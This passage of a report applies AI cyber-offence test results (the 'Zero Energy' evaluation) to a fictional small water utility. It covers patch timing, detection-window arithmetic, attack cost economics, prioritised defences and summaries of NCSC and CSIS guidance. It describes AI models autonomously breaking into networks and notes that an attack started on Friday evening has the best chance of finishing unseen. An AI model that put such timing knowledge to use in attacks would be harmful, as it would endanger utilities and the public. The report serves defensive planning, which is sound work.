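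Costs determine how many targets are worth attacking. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in a hundred attacks on small utilities ends in a $20,000 ransom, so each attack brings in $200 on average. The attacker would lose money at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 on Zero Energy, but would make a small profit at GPT-6.2 Astra's $168. The break-even success rate falls from 2.1% to 0.8%. The true threshold is higher because a real criminal also has to get in, negotiate and launder the money. Even so, a utility can no longer assume that it is too small to attack, and a hostile state may not care about profit at all.

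### Tarn Valley's plan after Zero Energy

In this example, Tarn Valley updates its gateway every 30 days, its one IT employee reads the alarm log at nine each weekday morning, and the engineer's workstation still connects the office to the plant. These figures are made up, and a real utility should measure its own.

**Patching.** Suppose the gateway's maker patches six serious flaws a year. If the time to write an exploit falls from 20 days to one, the gateway's total exposure rises from about ten days a year to 84, using the same calculation as the earlier patching example. Installing every patch within a day would cut that to roughly zero, excluding exposure to zero-days.

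**Detection.** At GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack time of 15.4 hours, about 54% of attacks that start at a random time would finish before anyone looked. When the next check is 24 hours away, an attack finishes unseen if it starts within 8.6 hours of the last one. Over the 72-hour weekend gap, it has 56.6 hours in which to start. The four 24-hour gaps and the weekend add up to 91 of the week's 168 hours. The share is 84% at the model's fastest time, 5 hours and 18 minutes, and 18% at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours. These figures assume that the employee recognises every alarm. An attacker who waits for Friday evening has a higher chance of finishing unseen than any of these percentages.

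**Separation.** Zero Energy has no plant, so its times only cover how long a model takes to gain control of the office network. In the Booz Allen laboratory test described earlier, models went from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. As long as the workstation connects both networks, the manager should assume that crossing to the plant takes an attacker too little time to give defenders a useful delay.

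Faster patching reduces the number of break-ins, and faster detection stops more of them from succeeding. If the office network is separated from the plant controls, the worst outcome of an office network break-in is a locked billing system rather than unsafe water. The order below therefore puts measures that protect drinking water first, then favours those that are quick to carry out.

1. **Disconnect the workstation from the plant network.** This takes an afternoon. The engineer has to drive in at night again, and someone has to phone through the daily readings. It protects the plant from an office intruder however they got in, though not from malware on a USB stick.
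2. **Update the gateway, require a second login check, and take everything unnecessary off the internet.** This takes about a week and stops most of the attacks that criminals actually use.
3. **Rehearse running the plant by hand.** The staff need printed safe settings, offline copies of the controllers' programs and a float switch they have tested. The Israeli food producer whose compressors were destroyed needed most of a week to rebuild its cooling system. Two operators on 12-hour shifts could run Tarn Valley for about that long, so the utility should arrange to borrow staff from a neighbour.
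4. **Hire round-the-clock monitoring.** This takes two months. A service that disconnects a machine within an hour of an alarm could stop the median attack if the alarm came in the first 14.4 hours, but only in the first 4.3 hours for the fastest.
5. **Separate the networks permanently.** A one-way link would send readings out and let nothing in. The project takes nine months.
6. **Replace the old controllers.** This takes years.

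At Tarn Valley, monitoring comes after the first three fixes because it costs more than all three combined and depends on an attack raising an alarm in time, whereas disconnecting a cable works without an alarm. A security consultant might put monitoring first, and for a bank that would be right.

### How late the permanent fix will be

The manager can check whether a fix will be ready before attackers can run a comparable model on their own machines:

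lead time = delay before open availability − delay in learning of the result − time to complete the fix

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, half a month after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the first delay is 4 to 7 months, the range from AISI's July comparison of open and closed models, the lead time for the nine-month separation project is between 4 − 0.5 − 9 = −5.5 months and 7 − 0.5 − 9 = −2.5 months. Tarn Valley would then finish 2.5 to 5.5 months too late. KBY Technologies puts the first delay at 4 to 6 months, based on AISI's reporting, in which case Tarn Valley would finish at least 3.5 months too late.

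| Fix | Time to complete | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway update and second login check | 0.25 months | 3.25 to 6.25 months early |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | 2 months | 1.5 to 4.5 months early |
| Permanent separation | 9 months | 2.5 to 5.5 months late |

The delay is uncertain, and the theft of a closed model could eliminate it. The project could also take 50% longer than planned, which would make it 7 to 10 months late. But the decision doesn't depend on exact numbers, because the project would finish in time only if the delay were at least nine and a half months.

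The choice of starting date matters more. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, also solved Zero Energy. If the count starts on that date, Tarn Valley took about three months to learn of the result, and its project would finish five to eight months late.

Zero Energy may also be the wrong test for this utility. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November, has already completed attacks on simulated networks that are better protected than Tarn Valley's office, so the office has no lead time left.

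The first three fixes therefore have to protect the plant until the permanent separation is ready. If the engineer needs remote access one night, someone on site can plug in the cable for the call and unplug it afterwards. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, tells organisations to assume that they will be compromised. For Tarn Valley, this means planning to keep the water running when the office network fails.

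### What the NCSC advised

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day the Zero Energy results came out. KBY Technologies lists the document's three priorities. Organisations should start with internet-facing systems and remove unneeded access. For each system that remains internet-facing, they should check that they know it is exposed, maintain it fast enough, can detect suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it.

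The second priority is legacy systems. If an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an old system that faces the internet, it should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside. The third priority covers the rest of the network and includes passkeys (logins tied to a device instead of a password) or a second login check, tested backups, rehearsed incident responses, and the removal of unsupported software.

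The NCSC said the test results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks. It also said any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

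Patching within hours is hard for a utility with only one IT employee, who will sometimes be on holiday. There will also be more patches to install. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned of a flood of them for problems that had built up over decades. Automatic updates would help with the gateway. Taking systems off the internet helps more, because a system that outsiders can't reach seldom needs patching within hours. This is a good reason for the NCSC to have put reducing exposure first.

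The NCSC's November guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, dealt with real attacks by AI agents. According to its description of the incidents, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), agents tried to find and exploit flaws across an organisation's internet-facing services in quick succession. Some services went down. In other cases the attackers gained a foothold, which agents or people then used to go further. A utility should therefore plan for its website or gateway to fail under the load even if nobody gets in.

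The first lesson that Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, drew from November's attacks was that organisations need to control what outsiders can reach, and the agency later drew the same first lesson from the test. Organisations also need to be ready to detect and respond to an attack. Whitehouse's advice was based on criminals using ordinary tools and the agency's on a model inventing its own, so an operator who doubts that the test was realistic still has a reason to follow the advice.

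### Advice for particular sectors

New Zealand's agency gives the most suitable advice for water and energy companies. It tells organisations to reduce internet exposure, especially for administrators' login pages, legacy systems and systems related to operational technology. An operator that can't do everything at once can start with those three.

Statements from authorities in communications and finance give operators general direction more than deadlines. In November, the British communications regulator Ofcom told providers in an open letter that they must understand the threats to their own networks, assess the risks and take proportionate action. Martin notes that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, has raised concerns about frontier AI similar to those of the Five Eyes.

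The same test result should lead to different priorities in different sectors. A bank already has people watching its network, so it should find out whether they could stop a five-hour attack at three in the morning. A power company can send crews to operate substations by hand, but it needs enough crews for all the substations that might fail at once. A hospital can't disconnect its patient records for a week as easily as Tarn Valley can disconnect a workstation, so it needs a way to treat patients using paper records. It also needs to keep ventilators and infusion pumps on a separate network from e-mail.

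### A large operator, a small one and a national agency

A large public operator, such as a state-owned railway, has a security team and can run its own tests. It can let an AI agent attack a copy of its systems, as AISI did with its own cloud platform, and measure when the first alarm sounds. But its size is a problem because it may have thousands of old systems, some of them forgotten, and purchasing rules that can turn a nine-month project into a three-year one. A sensible first step, which KBY Technologies suggests, is to list every service that outsiders can reach, name an owner for each, and mark those that nobody can patch within a day.

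A small private operator like Tarn Valley should buy protection instead of building it. It can require automatic updates in its contract with the gateway's supplier and share a monitoring service with neighbouring utilities. Its manager does not need to read system cards. It is more useful to regularly answer whether the operator's way of managing vulnerabilities has to change now that AI can find so many more of them, a question New Zealand's NCSC suggests for senior leaders.

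Money is the harder problem. Constantin quotes the NCSC's Richard Horne as saying, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap." The NCSC's *Cyber chief* calls for urgent investment, but Tarn Valley funds both its security and its pipes from customers' bills.

A national agency can't patch a utility's gateway, but it can help many operators at once. If 300 utilities use the same gateway, persuading its maker to switch on automatic updates will probably do more than sending each utility a letter. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US government act as a clearinghouse that decides which flaws to patch first. It also recommends that Congress fund work by vulnerable groups, including local utilities, and that CISA design a system for tracking breaches so that one victim's experience helps the next.

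Futurescot reports that the NCSC and Britain's science and technology department are launching a "Cyber Shield" that will use frontier AI to find and respond to risks across the country. It could help operators that will never have a security team, but Tarn Valley would be unwise to wait for it. CSIS says the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings, and it warns that attackers could move faster than defenders during the transition.

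### What operators need from a test report

| Information | Why Tarn Valley needs it | What the Zero Energy results provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sector and equipment | To judge whether the test resembles its own systems | A fictional research company with no plant |
| Starting access | To know which defences the attacker had already passed | Inside the network, without login details |
| Defences present | To see which protections failed and which were missing | A description of both |
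| Detection | To set a target for responding | No figure for a human team, because nobody was watching |
| Time and cost | To judge how many attackers could afford it | Medians for each model that succeeded |

Zero Energy's report is better than most, but its biggest gap is still detection. Suppose a 15-hour attack sets off its first clear alarm after two hours. A monitoring service that takes half a day to respond would still stop it. If the first alarm came after 14 hours, the same service would respond too late, and Tarn Valley would do better to spend the money on separation. Tarn Valley can't tell which case applies from the attack's total length alone.

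Booz Allen scores its Cyber Weapon Index from network traffic, machine logs and intrusion-detection alarms, not from a model's own account of what it did. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the test ran against a defended company network and that only Claude Mythos reached the end. The models worked without supporting software, and according to the headline, adding a cheap piece of it erased the ranking. The ranking is of little use to a defender, since an attacker will use whatever combination of model and software works. The logs would be far more valuable if they showed when each attack first became visible.

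Testers who worry that publishing such details would help attackers avoid detection could publish the time of the first alarm and the kind of log that recorded it, but withhold the rule that triggered it. An operator could then check whether it keeps that kind of log.

### If the advice is the same as before

The NCSC says none of its December advice is new. Organisations have heard for years that they should patch, use two-step verification, keep backups and separate their networks. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Tarn Valley should have done all this anyway and that the tests add nothing.

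The sceptic is mostly right about the gateway. Leaving an internet-facing system unpatched was already unsafe before anyone tested a frontier model, and the attacks the NCSC has seen are enough reason to fix it.

But Tarn Valley never had the money to follow all the old advice at once, so it needs to know what to do first and by when. Monthly updates were defensible when exploits took three weeks. Reading the alarm log each morning made sense when intruders took weeks to spread. The nine-month separation project could wait for next year's budget when only a skilled engineer could misuse the controllers. The advice has not changed, but the test results weaken the case for each of these departures from it.

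Zero Energy also casts doubt on one reading of the old advice, that good automatic defences are enough. An operator that had completed the whole checklist but had nobody to respond at night would have learned on 1 December that its defences might not be enough.
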